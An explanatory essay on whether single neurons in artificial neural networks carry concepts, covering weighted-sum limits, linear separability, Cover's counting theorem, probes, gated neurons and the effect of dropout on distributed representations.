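# Why single neurons are weak carriers of concepts: weighted sums, distributed representations and dropout

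## Neurons, concepts and dropout: what the dispute is about

An artificial neural network uses layers of simple calculations to turn an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or the next word. Each layer consists of neurons, and each neuron produces one number. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out how trained networks reach their outputs, would have a much easier job if each number stood for one concept, meaning a property of the input that people can name, such as "dog", "French text" or "plural subject". Sometimes a number does, but *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), a study from the AI company Anthropic, reported that this seems to be rare in large language models.

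Researchers give two reasons for not trusting a single neuron to represent a concept. The first is that a neuron computes a single weighted sum, which seems too simple to detect a dog. The second is that dropout, a training method that switches neurons off at random, pushes networks to spread each concept over many neurons, because a concept kept in one neuron would be lost whenever that neuron was switched off. People probably conflate these reasons because they lead to the same practical advice, but either could be true while the other is false.

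### What a neuron computes

A neuron takes the numbers x = (x₁, x₂, …) from the layer below, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and passes the total through a fixed nonlinear function:

h = φ(w·x + b)

Here w is the list of weights, b is a constant called the bias, and φ is very often the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Training adjusts w and b, while the designers choose φ.

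A neuron only computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a bias and applies a ReLU. In *Neuron Interpretation*, a set of teaching notes, Feucht and Bau (2024) give an example with no bias, where the inputs are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 and the weights are 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01. The weighted sum is 0.068 − 0.008 + 0.606 = 0.666, which is positive, so the ReLU leaves it unchanged. With a bias of −1, the total would be −0.334 and the neuron would output zero.

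Their toy layer has two more neurons, which read the same three inputs with other weights. Their sums are 1.574 and −3.018, and the ReLU turns the second into zero. The layer's activations are therefore (0.666, 1.574, 0), which can be pictured as a point in a three-dimensional space with one axis per neuron. The same picture applies to a real layer, which has hundreds or thousands of axes. In convolutional networks, which process images by sliding small filters across them, "neuron" here means a whole channel, which is one filter and the map of responses it produces. Feucht and Bau note that some researchers reserve the word for a single position within the map.

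### Directions, and why the axes might be special

A direction is a fixed weighting of all the neurons in a layer. Reading the layer along a direction means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results. In the toy layer, the weights (0.6, 0.8, 0) give 1.66, and the weights (1, 0, 0) give 0.666, which is the first neuron's activation. So a single neuron is itself a direction, with a weight of 1 on itself and 0 on every other neuron, as Bau Lab's *Geometry of Distributed Representations* describes it. The same space contains infinitely many other directions, and it isn't obvious why anyone should look for concepts along the single-neuron directions in particular.

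In some layers, there is no reason to expect single neurons to represent concepts. Word embeddings, the lists of numbers that language models use for words, have a "gender" direction. Subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gives a list close to the one for "queen". But no single coordinate has to correspond to gender, and Elhage and colleagues explain why with a thought experiment. If we multiply every word's list by an invertible matrix M and build the inverse of M into the weights that read it, every coordinate holds a different number but the network's outputs stay the same. Any meaning a coordinate seemed to have therefore depended on an arbitrary choice of coordinates.

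That trick doesn't work with a ReLU, which acts on each coordinate separately, so rotating the space beforehand changes which numbers it sets to zero. The axes therefore matter to the computation in a way other directions don't. A privileged basis is a set of axes that the architecture or the training treats differently from other directions, so that concepts have a reason to align with them. A layer can have a privileged basis and still represent its concepts in directions that don't align with it. The definition includes training because of a finding in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023). The paper reports extreme values concentrated on particular coordinates in a part of a language model, even though the architecture gives no coordinate there a special role. It tentatively attributes them to Adam, the algorithm that updates the weights,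 which rescales each weight's update separately.

### Local, redundant and distributed codes

Suppose a layer has four neurons, each either on (1) or off (0). There are several ways for it to register "dog".

In a local code, a single neuron carries each concept. If neuron 1 is on for dogs, neuron 2 for cars, neuron 3 for trees and neuron 4 for cups, a dog produces (1, 0, 0, 0). *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) describes this as the most straightforward scheme, easy to understand because the network's structure mirrors the structure of the knowledge it contains. Its weakness is that silencing neuron 1 removes every trace of dogs from the layer.

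In a redundant code, several neurons each carry the same concept. For example, if neurons 1 and 2 are both on for dogs and neurons 3 and 4 are both on for cars, a dog produces (1, 1, 0, 0). If neuron 1 is silenced, neuron 2 still signals the dog, provided that the next layer responds to either neuron alone. An observer could still tell what each neuron means by looking at it alone.

In a distributed code, a concept can be read only from the joint pattern of neurons. Four on-off neurons have sixteen possible patterns, so they can distinguish sixteen concepts. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) discusses a dense code of this kind for coloured shapes. Suppose (1, 0, 1, 1) stands for "dog", the other fifteen patterns stand for other concepts, and all sixteen are equally common. Neuron 1 is on for eight of the sixteen concepts, so seeing it on raises the chance of a dog only from one in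 sixteen to one in eight, whereas the full pattern identifies the concept exactly. But silencing neuron 1 changes the pattern for "dog" to (0, 0, 1, 1), which stands for a different concept.

Robustness comes from having spare neurons, which both local and distributed codes can have or lack, although people often take "distributed" to mean "robust". This distributed code isn't robust because it uses every pattern it has, so losing a single neuron turns one concept into another.

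### Many concepts on one neuron, or many neurons for one concept

Two facts about a network are easy to confuse here. A neuron may respond to several unrelated concepts, in which case researchers call it polysemantic. Or a concept may involve several neurons. The redundant code above has the second property without the first: "dog" takes up two neurons, and neither of them does anything else. The reverse also happens. A neuron that is on for dogs and for cars, in a layer where no other neuron reacts to either, is polysemantic although each concept occupies only one neuron. (The next layer could not tell a dog from a car, but it would know that it had one of them.)

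In the classic definition of a distributed representation, given by Hinton and colleagues in 1986, each entity is a pattern over many neurons and each neuron helps represent many entities. Course slides from the University of Toronto call this "a many-to-many relationship". Later authors often keep only half of the definition. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) describes distributed coding as the representation of a concept by patterns across multiple neurons, which would include two duplicate neurons that each represent only dogs. *Polysemantic Dropout* (2025) goes further and uses "redundancy" for the spreading of features over neurons in general, which it contrasts with a code of single-meaning neurons. That contrast fails for the duplicate dog neurons, which are both redundant and single-meaning.

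Copying reduces the number of concepts that a group of neurons can hold, while packing increases it. Four neurons hold two concepts if everything is stored twice, four in the local code, and sixteen in the dense code, though the dense code holds only one at a time. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) separates copying from packing for this reason, and proposes that redundant copies leave capacity for fewer concepts. Superposition is packing, because it uses overlapping directions to represent more concepts than there are neurons.

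A code can also be local for one concept and distributed for another. If one neuron is on for anything green and another for anything square, then "green" has its own neuron while "green square" needs both. Roy (2012), in *A theory of the brain*, makes a similar point about an old model of reading, in which the neuron for a letter is active in many different words but still has a clear meaning by itself. So showing that a neuron responds to many things proves little without specifying which concepts are being considered. Roy's test for a local code is whether a neuron's activity has a meaning that does not depend on other neurons' activity, and he explicitly allows duplicate neurons.

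### Three ways to "carry" a concept

The claim that a neuron carries "dog" can mean at least three things. It can mean that the neuron fires for dogs and little else (selectivity). It can mean that someone who sees only the neuron's activation can tell whether a dog is present (decodability). Or it can mean that the network's output changes when the neuron is removed (necessity), which researchers test by ablation, setting the neuron to zero or to its average value. In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Freiesleben (2023) says that part of a network represents a concept only if it is active when the concept is present and removing or manipulating it changes the role the concept plays in the prediction.

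These can differ. Here are four imaginary neurons, each tested for "dog", assuming that the later layers use all of them.

| Neuron | Selective? | Decodable? | Necessary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| On for every dog and nothing else, with an identical twin | Yes | Yes | No, the twin suffices |
| Off for every dog, on for everything else | No | Yes | Yes |
| On for poodles and nothing else | Yes | Poorly, it misses other breeds | Only for poodles |
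| Neuron 1 of the dense code above | No, on for seven other concepts | Barely | Yes |

If the later layers give a neuron a weight of zero, the neuron can be perfectly selective for a concept, and the concept can be perfectly decodable from it, without the neuron having any effect on the network's output.

Experiments on real networks provide evidence for both sides. Feucht and Bau describe one on a network that classifies scenes, in which removing a single "snow" neuron cut accuracy on ski resorts by 9 to 10%. The neuron affected the category one would expect, but removing it was far from enough to make ski resorts unrecognisable. Freiesleben cites work in which removing neurons that looked meaningful had little or no effect on performance.

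The usual tool for decoding a concept is a linear probe, a weighted sum fitted with labelled examples to read the concept off a layer's activations. Olah imagines a layer with a separate neuron for every combination of colour and shape, such as red circle, red square and blue circle. A probe can detect "red" without error by adding up the neurons for red shapes, even though no neuron stands for red alone. In Olah's view, it would be wrong to treat "red" as one of the layer's features at all. A successful probe therefore shows that a layer contains the information, but not that any neuron in it carries the concept.

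### Dropout

*Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (Hinton et al., 2012) introduced dropout in its best-known form, in which each hidden neuron has a 50% chance of being left out on each training example. More generally, each neuron is set to zero with probability d, the dropout rate, and kept with probability q = 1 − d. Current implementations multiply the activations of the kept neurons by 1/q so that the average activation stays the same. With q = 0.8, an activation of 1.574 becomes about 1.97 on an average of four steps out of five and zero on the rest. Both the dropping and the rescaling stop after training.

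*Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks* (2025) states the common view that dropout encourages distributed representations because it prevents reliance on single neurons. *Pruning-induced phases in fully-connected neural networks* (2026) gives the example of a network that reads handwritten digits and has one neuron for vertical lines, which a neighbouring neuron relies on to recognise a "1". If dropout sometimes silences the first neuron, others have to learn vertical lines as well, so no single neuron is indispensable.

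The conclusion doesn't follow from the example. If several neurons all learn vertical lines, the code is redundant, but each neuron may be as easy to interpret as before. *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?* (2018) points out that at a dropout rate of 20%, a concept on one neuron is untouched 80% of the time and lost entirely the other 20%, while a fully distributed concept is always damaged but loses only a fifth of its information. Duplicating the neuron also reduces the risk of losing the concept, since dropout removes both copies on only 4% of steps. Dropout therefore penalises dependence on one neuron, but that doesn't settle whether training will produce copies or a distributed pattern.

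### Where the two arguments part ways

The weighted-sum argument and the dropout argument both imply that single neurons are weak carriers of concepts, but they differ on where the weakness should appear, which makes them testable.

If a weighted sum is too weak to detect a concept, every network should show the weakness, whatever its training method, including dropout. Linear probes should fail for the same reason as neurons, since reading a layer along any direction also means taking one weighted sum. The dense code shows what a counterexample would look like. No single neuron in it carries much information about dogs, but the weights (1, −1, 1, 1) give a dog a score of 3 and every other pattern 2 or less, so one weighted sum and a threshold always identify the dog.

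*Net2Vec* (2018) provides some evidence from real image networks. It compared single neurons with learned weightings of many neurons and found that the weightings were better on average, both at recognising a concept and at marking where it appears in the picture. Because a learned weighting is still one direction, this gap is evidence against relying on single neurons more than against weighted sums. However, some categories of concept did consistently worse than others under both methods, which leaves some room for the argument against weighted sums.

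If dropout is the cause, networks trained without it should have plenty of neurons that carry concepts, and the number should fall as the dropout rate rises. Linear probes could work well at every dropout rate, because this explanation concerns where the network puts a concept and is compatible with weighted sums carrying it. Removing one neuron should also do less damage in a network trained with dropout than in an otherwise identical network trained without it. Finding weak neurons in a single network cannot decide between the two explanations, since both predict them there. Deciding requires comparing networks that differ only in dropout, reading each one both one neuron at a time and along directions that combine many neurons.

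## The argument that one weighted sum is too weak to detect a concept

The claim that a weighted sum is too weak to detect a concept rests on two facts about neurons. A neuron divides its possible inputs with a single flat boundary, and it outputs a single number. Both facts limit what a neuron can do, but these limits are too narrow to support the claim.

### A single flat boundary

For a neuron with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, the points where w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b equals zero form a straight line. A ReLU neuron is active on one side of that line and outputs zero on the other. With three inputs the boundary is a plane, and with thousands it is a hyperplane, which is also flat. The region on one side of a hyperplane is called a half-space. Requiring an activation above 5 instead of above zero shifts the boundary without bending it.

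If two inputs lie in a half-space, so does their average. A neuron that applies a threshold to a weighted sum of pixels therefore fires for the average of any two images it fires for, and doesn't fire for the average of any two it doesn't fire for. In a photograph's negative, every brightness v between 0 and 1 becomes 1 − v, so the average of a photograph and its negative is the same uniform grey rectangle whether the photograph shows a dog or a cat. No single neuron can fire for both versions of the dog and neither version of the cat, because it would have to both fire and not fire for that rectangle. People, however, can tell a dog from a cat in a negative. The online chapter *Linear Separability* gives the general rule that a flat boundary can separate two finite sets of points exactly when their convex hulls don't overlap, where the convex hull of a set contains every weighted average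 of its points.

The smallest case of this kind is exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two things is true. Number agreement in English works this way. Let x₁ be 1 if the subject is plural and x₂ be 1 if the verb is plural. "The dog barks" (0, 0) and "the dogs bark" (1, 1) are fine, while "the dogs barks" (1, 0) and "the dog bark" (0, 1) are mistakes. A neuron that fires only for mistakes would have to satisfy four conditions:

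- b ≤ 0
- w₁ + b > 0
- w₂ + b > 0
- w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. Adding the first and last gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0. These can't both be true, so no choice of weights works. As with the photographs, the two correct sentences and the two mistakes have the same average, (0.5, 0.5).

### How many labellings are out of reach

Exclusive-or might be a rare nuisance or a typical case. To find out, one can take p points, consider all 2ᵖ ways of labelling each of them "yes" or "no", and count how many of those labellings a flat boundary can reproduce. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, gave the count that now usually goes by his name and the date of his 1965 journal article, although he credited several earlier authors with versions of the theorem. For a neuron with n adjustable weights, including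 the bias, the number is

C(p, n) = 2 × [(p−1 choose 0) + (p−1 choose 1) + … + (p−1 choose n−1)]

The formula assumes that the points are in general position, which in a plane means that no three lie on one line. A weighted sum of two inputs has three adjustable weights, including the bias, so it can produce 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 possible labellings of four points. If the points are the corners of a square, the two missing labellings are exclusive-or and its opposite.

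*Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* (Orhan, 2014) derives the formula by adding one point at a time. A line can produce all eight labellings of three points. When a fourth point is added, each of those eight extends to at least one labelling of all four. It extends to two if the line can pass through the new point while keeping the first three labels, because a small shift then puts the new point on either side. Forcing the line through a given point leaves two of its three weights adjustable, so the number of labellings that allow this is C(3, 2) = 6. The total is 8 + 6 = 14. The same step works for any number of points and weights.

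When p = 2n, the sum covers the first half of a symmetric row of binomial coefficients, so a neuron can reproduce exactly half of all labellings. Cover therefore proposed two patterns per weight as the natural capacity of a threshold device. For large n, the share of labellings a neuron can reproduce drops steeply around that point. A neuron with 100 weights can reproduce nearly every labelling of 150 points and half of those of 200 points, but fewer than one in 100 million of those of 300 points. A neuron that takes input from a layer of 4,096 others has 4,097 weights, so it could fit arbitrary labels for roughly 8,200 photographs, while image collections often contain millions.

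Cover's count doesn't settle the matter, because concepts aren't arbitrary labellings. The count treats a labelling produced by tossing a coin for each photograph the same as "dog". *Curse of dimensionality*, a 37steps article on pattern recognition, says that the assumption of equally probable labellings does not hold in practice at all, and becomes less realistic as the sample grows. Cover left "bunching according to category" out of his analysis. Dogs do bunch, because they have fur, snouts and four legs in common, so a boundary that puts most of them on the right side will probably get the next one right too. Cover's count measures how much a neuron can memorise, which is little guide to how well it can detect something that has a pattern.

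### One number for presence, position and pose

A better objection is that a neuron outputs only one number. Hinton, Krizhevsky and Wang (2011), in *Transforming Auto-encoders*, argued that convolutional networks were misguided in using a single number to summarise a local group of feature detectors. Such a network typically keeps the strongest response in each small region and discards its location. After several rounds of this, the activations may indicate that a nose and a mouth are present, but not exactly where they are. This is a serious loss for recognising whose face it is, because that depends on the precise arrangement of the parts.

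They proposed replacing the single number with the output of a "capsule", a small group of neurons. A capsule outputs the probability that something is present and several numbers for its pose, meaning its position, orientation and size. The pose of a mouth implies where the whole face should be, and so does the pose of a nose. If the two predictions agree, the parts are probably arranged as a face.

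To train a first layer of capsules, the researchers gave a network of 30 capsules a picture of a handwritten digit and the distance to shift it. Each capsule computed a position (x, y) and a probability p. The network added the required shift to x and y, drew the capsule's contribution at the new place, and multiplied it by p so that inactive capsules drew nothing. The network could produce the correct shifted picture only if x and y followed the true position of whatever the capsule had learned to recognise, and they did. With nine pose outputs per capsule, the method also handled rotation, scaling and shearing. A capsule cannot represent two instances of the same thing at once, which the researchers concede is a serious limitation. *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules*, by Sabour, Frosst and Hinton, later represented presence and pose with a single list of numbers, treated as an arrow. The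 arrow's length gives the probability that the thing exists, and its direction gives the pose.

The objection is right that a single activation of 0.3 can't convey to the next layer both how clearly a nose is visible and how far to the left it is. But the 2011 capsule design still represents presence with a single number, p. The capsule needs more outputs to represent other properties, such as position.

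Some properties need two numbers even when pose isn't involved. If the seven days of the week are spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1 and scored along the direction of Monday, Monday scores 1, Tuesday and Sunday both score 0.62, Wednesday and Saturday −0.22, and Thursday and Friday −0.90. A threshold of 0.8 picks out only Monday, but the score doesn't distinguish Tuesday from Sunday. A slightly tilted direction would give seven different scores, though Tuesday and Sunday would still score almost the same. If the days shaded into one another continuously, every score apart from the highest and lowest would occur at two places on the circle, whatever the direction.

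Language models do contain such circles. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for them with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks trained to reconstruct a layer's activations from a few directions in a large learned dictionary. They grouped similar directions and plotted the activations reconstructed from each group. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week and the months of the year lay around circles in calendar order.

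They also defined such a pattern as genuinely multidimensional if no rotation and shift of the axes can split it into parts that vary independently or parts that never occur together. Latitude and longitude might fail this test because they could vary independently. A dog's breed might fail because it is a list of alternatives, each of which could have its own direction. In practice the researchers could only measure how close a pattern came to meeting this definition. By this measure, the days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000 groups of dictionary items in GPT-2.

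To check that the models used the circles, they asked Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as what day comes two days after Monday. They moved the activation to another day's place on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the layer's whole activation with the one from a prompt about the other day. Two weighted sums were therefore nearly enough to specify the day, at least for this task.

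In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B represents the months on a circle but doesn't work out "six months after August" by moving around that circle. It adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 into February. The model does represent the intermediate sum on several circles, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, but these are part of ordinary decimal arithmetic and are unrelated to the calendar.

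The other paper, *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026), examines the gaps between the days. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early" and "very late" shifted a weekday towards the previous or the following day, which suggested that the circle represents time continuously. *Spokes, not a Ring* reproduced the shifts but found that they were small, at most 6.3 degrees for explicit clock times, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, whereas an equally large move in a direction outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours.

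The researchers conclude that the weekdays behave more like seven separate states arranged in a circle. When a prompt expressed doubt between two days, the activation mostly stayed close to the line from the centre to one day and moved inwards along it, rather than around the circle. A single number can roughly express this, because the day has one direction and the distance along it represents confidence. Weekdays may be an easy case for this view, since there are only seven, and the researchers leave continuous properties such as colour for later work.

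Even on a truly continuous circle, a single weighted sum could still detect one chosen property. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Olah points out that each point on such a shape defines a direction from the centre, so any predefined property still has a direction. One number is therefore enough to tell whether the day is Tuesday, although identifying which day it is takes two. The scalar-output argument is right about quantities with many possible values, such as pose, but it doesn't apply to yes-or-no concepts such as "dog".

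### A deep neuron does not start from pixels

The flat-boundary argument looks strongest when the inputs are raw, as with the dog and its negative. Most neurons in a deep network instead take the outputs of other neurons as inputs, which changes what a flat boundary can separate.

Exclusive-or shows how. Add a layer of two ReLU neurons that both compute x₁ + x₂, the second with a bias of −1:

a = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), c = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

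The pair (a, c) is (0, 0) for the correct sentence (0, 0), (2, 1) for the correct sentence (1, 1), and (1, 0) for both mistakes. A neuron in the next layer can compute a − 2c, which is 0 for both correct sentences and 1 for both mistakes. With a threshold of 0.5, its boundary is a straight line in terms of a and c. In terms of the original inputs, the neuron responds to a strip between two parallel lines, which no single line could mark out.

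Cover's report already made the general point that a weighted sum of fixed nonlinear measurements can draw a curved boundary in the space of the original patterns, although the boundary is flat in the space of measurements. Measurements that include products of pairs of inputs, for example, allow boundaries shaped like spheres or cones. The counting formula still applies, with n now the number of measurements. A deep network differs mainly in that it learns its measurements. Once earlier neurons together respond to an edge regardless of which side is brighter, a picture and its photographic negative give the layers above the same input, so the negative is no longer a problem.

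An image classifier usually computes its score for "dog" as a weighted sum of the activations in its final hidden layer, and its score for "cat" as another. The difference between the scores determines which is higher, and it is also a weighted sum. So if a classifier of this type can tell dogs from cats, its final hidden layer must represent them in a way that lets a flat boundary separate them.

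A neuron in an earlier layer may be unable to respond to dogs in general if the layers before it have not yet grouped pictures of dogs together. But this weakness depends on the neuron's layer, while the argument was supposed to apply to all neurons.

### Separating one item from millions

A flat boundary can separate one point from a crowd more easily in many dimensions than in two. Intuitions about flat boundaries come from two-dimensional drawings, where no line can cut off a point that has neighbours on every side, but layers of real networks have hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Gorban and Tyukin (2017) proved in *Stochastic Separation Theorems* that if 2.7 million points are drawn at random from a ball in 100 dimensions, then with a probability above 99% every point has a flat boundary that separates it from all the others.

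This is because almost all the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies near its surface, and two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost always close to perpendicular. To isolate a point x, the weights are set to x scaled to length 1, so that the weighted sum measures how far each point extends in the direction of x. If the ball has radius 1 and the threshold is 0.707, x fails to reach the threshold only if it lies within 0.707 of the centre, which has a probability of 0.707¹⁰⁰, or about one in 10¹⁵. The chance that any particular other point exceeds the threshold is at most half of that. With 2.7 million points, there are about 7.3 trillion ordered pairs, and the chances of failure add up to about 0.3%.

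The number of points from which one weighted sum can separate a random point grows very quickly with dimension. *One-Trial Correction of Legacy AI Systems and Stochastic Separation Theorems* (2016) gives about a 99.6% chance of separating a random point from a billion others in 50 dimensions. Gorban and Tyukin also show that two thresholds in sequence do far better than one. In 100 dimensions, two can separate a random point from 7 × 10¹⁶ others with a failure rate below 5 in a billion. They intend the method for repairing AI systems. An extra threshold could recognise the one input on which a system made a mistake and correct the response, without changing how the system responds to anything else. They also suggest that the effect could help to explain why some neurons in the brain respond so selectively.

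This is consistent with Cover's count, according to which a neuron with 101 weights can handle arbitrary labels for only about 202 points, because Gorban and Tyukin consider only the 2.7 million labellings in which one point is "yes" and all the others are "no". Those are a tiny share of the possible labellings, all of which Cover considered.

The theorem only partly answers the weakness argument, because it isolates one photograph and "dog" covers a great many. It also assumes independent random points, whereas a network produces similar activations for similar inputs. *General stochastic separation theorems with optimal bounds* (2020) extends the results to other distributions. In one of them, each point is drawn from a small ball around a fixed centre, and the guarantee only becomes meaningful in rather high dimensions, with smaller balls requiring more dimensions. The theorem does show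 that in high dimensions a neuron with the right weights can be extremely selective, even though its boundary is flat.

### Neurons that multiply

Many current language models don't use the simple neuron that the argument describes. In Llama-3.1-8B, a neuron takes two weighted sums of the same inputs and multiplies them:

h = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x)

Here g and u are two separate lists of weights, and SiLU is a smooth version of the ReLU that dips slightly below zero for negative inputs. Engineers call this a gated neuron because the first factor can let the second through or block it.

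A single gated neuron can compute exclusive-or because it multiplies the SiLU of one weighted sum by a second weighted sum. Suppose the first sum is −1 for a singular subject and +1 for a plural one, and the second sum does the same for the verb. SiLU(1) is about 0.73 and SiLU(−1) about −0.27, so the output is 0.73 when both are plural, 0.27 when both are singular, −0.73 for a plural subject with a singular verb, and −0.27 for a singular subject with a plural verb. The output is therefore positive when subject and verb agree and negative when they don't. The impossibility proof above doesn't apply because it assumed a single weighted sum.

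Feucht and colleagues found neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that use the multiplication in something like this way. They traced the model's addition largely to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of one layer. Zeroing these 28 cut accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while zeroing all the other neurons in the layer cut it only to 86%. In questions about hours, days and months, about 17 of the 28 used one weighted sum to read the starting point and the other to read the number of steps. One of them has a gate that opens when the starting hour is a multiple of five, and a second sum that responds when the number of steps is one more than a multiple of five. Two others deal with odd and even totals, and silencing only those two made the model's predictions spread to neighbouring answers with the wrong parity.

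Feucht and colleagues also found that each of these neurons contributes an arrow in a plane, and that the arrows of neurons with the same period add up to one that points at the answer. Gating lets a neuron do more than the argument allows, because multiplication removes the restriction to a flat boundary. It doesn't affect the scalar-output argument, because each neuron still outputs one number and reading a position on a circle still takes several neurons.

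### Probes have the same form as neurons

The most direct test of the weakness argument is whether other things that compute one weighted sum can detect concepts. Two examples are a linear probe with a threshold and an SAE dictionary item. In the version that Engels and colleagues describe, the dictionary item's activation is the ReLU of one weighted sum of the layer's activations.

Both have the same form as a simple ReLU neuron in the next layer. Suppose a probe on layer 9 detects dogs. A neuron that reads layer 9 with the same weights, and a bias set to match the probe's threshold, will be active for exactly the inputs that the probe classifies as dogs. If such a neuron were too weak to detect dogs, the probe would be too.

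Yet probes often succeed. Engels and colleagues list earlier work that found single directions for whether a statement is true, the state of an Othello board, and quantities such as latitude and year of birth. SAE items have a more mixed record. Anthropic reports that it is easier to check whether a concept is present when an item fires than whether the item fires whenever the concept is present. To examine the second question, its researchers had the language model Claude rate how relevant a concept was to each of many thousands of snippets of text. The items did not match their concepts perfectly, and the researchers found some evidence that several items together represented a broad topic. Single weighted sums can therefore fall short in practice, but they do much better than one would expect from their form alone.

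The scalar-output argument is right that one weighted sum gives only one number, and the successes are also consistent with this. Researchers fit one weighted sum for a yes-or-no concept, but they fit two for a position on a circle, one for the sine of the angle and one for the cosine.

If a probe and a neuron have the same form, any difference in how well they carry a concept must come from their weights. A probe's weights are fitted to labelled examples of one concept, whereas a neuron's are trained for the network's whole task. Training doesn't require the neuron to represent any concept people have named, and the layers above can combine its output with those of all its neighbours. We therefore need to know which direction training gives each neuron and how often that direction matches a concept's. Direct comparisons between neurons and other directions help answer this, as does studying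 anything in training that favours some directions over others, including dropout.

A probe on a layer of 4,096 neurons has 4,097 weights, so by Cover's count it has a better than even chance of fitting random labels on fewer than about 8,200 examples. A perfect score on the examples used to fit it therefore doesn't show that the layer represents the concept. The probe has to be tested on new examples, and even then it may have learned something that merely accompanies the concept, such as grass in pictures of dogs.

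The more familiar reply is that a probe shows that a layer contains information, not that the network uses it. For example, Engels and colleagues found the weekday circles in GPT-2, yet GPT-2 answered only 8 of their 49 weekday questions correctly. Time of day also shifts the weekday activations systematically, and a probe could presumably learn to detect those shifts. But when Gupta and colleagues produced such shifts themselves, the model's predicted hour hardly changed.

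To show that a model uses what a probe detects, researchers have to change the activation along the probe's direction and check whether the output changes as predicted. Feucht and colleagues did this with probes fitted only on plain sums such as 8 + 5. In questions about months, weekdays and hours, they shifted the activations along the same directions towards a different total, and the model's answers tended to move to the month, day or hour that matched the new total. They had to make the shift ten times larger than the model's own activations would suggest, so the later layers may also rely on other directions.

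The rejoinder limits what a probe can show about how a network works, but it doesn't support the claim that weighted sums are too weak to detect a concept. A probe that recognises dogs in photographs it wasn't fitted to has detected them with a weighted sum, whether or not any later layer uses the same direction.

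## The argument that dropout makes networks spread concepts over many neurons

Training could in principle give a neuron the same weights as a successful probe. But according to the dropout argument, randomly silencing neurons during training makes a network less likely to represent a concept with only one of them.

Hinton and four co-authors introduced dropout in 2012 to reduce overfitting, not to change how networks represent concepts. An overfitted network does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. They blamed overfitting on co-adaptation, where a neuron is useful only in combination with several specific others. For example, one neuron might overshoot and another cancel the error. Such arrangements can fit the training examples closely and still fail on new ones. Dropout breaks them up because it often silences some of the neurons involved. In a layer of 20 neurons, each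 neuron has to be useful in a wide range of the 2¹⁹ = 524,288 combinations in which dropout can keep or silence the other 19.

Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014), in *Dropout*, compared dropout to a theory of why sexual reproduction evolved. In that theory, sex breaks up sets of genes that work well together, so a gene does better if it is useful alongside many different other genes. Srivastava and colleagues expected dropout to similarly push each neuron towards features that are useful without other neurons to correct its mistakes.

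People draw two different conclusions from this reasoning. One is that a neuron that can't depend on its partners should become more meaningful by itself, and so a better carrier of concepts. The other is that the next layer, which can't depend on any one neuron, should draw on several for each concept, so each neuron matters less. The inventors emphasised the first conclusion, and reported that neurons trained with dropout on handwritten digits looked more like detectors of pen strokes. The 2012 paper also describes naive Bayes, a classic statistical method, as an extreme case of dropout. Naive Bayes trains each input feature separately to predict the label and then multiplies the predictions, so every feature has to be informative by itself.

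The popular argument that dropout spreads concepts over many neurons relies on the other conclusion. Both conclusions could be true. For example, a network could spread the concept of a dog over several duplicate neurons that each represent only dogs.

### The cost of relying on one neuron

The pressure to spread follows from a short calculation. Suppose an output adds up contributions a₁, a₂, …, aₙ from a layer's neurons, where a contribution is the neuron's activation times the weight on it, and the correct output is t. With dropout, neuron i contributes aᵢ/q with probability q and nothing with probability d. On average it still contributes aᵢ, but the contribution now has a variance of

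q × (aᵢ/q)² − aᵢ² = (d/q)aᵢ²

Dropout silences each neuron independently, so the variances add up. The expected squared error of a noisy output is the squared error of its average plus its variance, which gives

expected error = (t − Σaᵢ)² + (d/q)Σaᵢ²

Without dropout, only the sum of the contributions matters. Dropout adds the second term, a penalty that depends on how the neurons divide that sum. Srivastava and colleagues derived a penalty of this form for linear regression with dropout on the inputs.

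Let t = 1 and d = 0.5, so that d/q = 1. If one neuron contributes the full 1, the output is 2 on half the steps and 0 on the other half, so it is wrong by 1 every time and the penalty is 1. If ten neurons contribute 0.1 each, the penalty is 10 × 0.01 = 0.1. Co-adaptation leads to a larger penalty than either. If one neuron contributes 1.5 and a partner corrects it with −0.5, the penalty is 2.25 + 0.25 = 2.5.

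The network can reduce its error further by keeping the total contribution slightly below the target of 1. If n equal neurons contribute a total of s, the expected error is (1 − s)² + s²/n. This is smallest at s = n/(n + 1), where it equals 1/(n + 1). The best total is 0.5 for one neuron, with an error of 0.5, and about 0.91 for ten neurons, with an error of about 0.09.

The penalty applies to each input separately, so spreading a concept over many neurons helps only if several of them are active for the same input. If a layer has one neuron for poodles, another for terriers and so on, "dog" involves many neurons, but the output for any picture of a poodle still depends on only one. The neurons that share a concept could be copies of each other or detect different things, such as fur and snouts, because the penalty depends only on how much each contributes to the output for a given picture.

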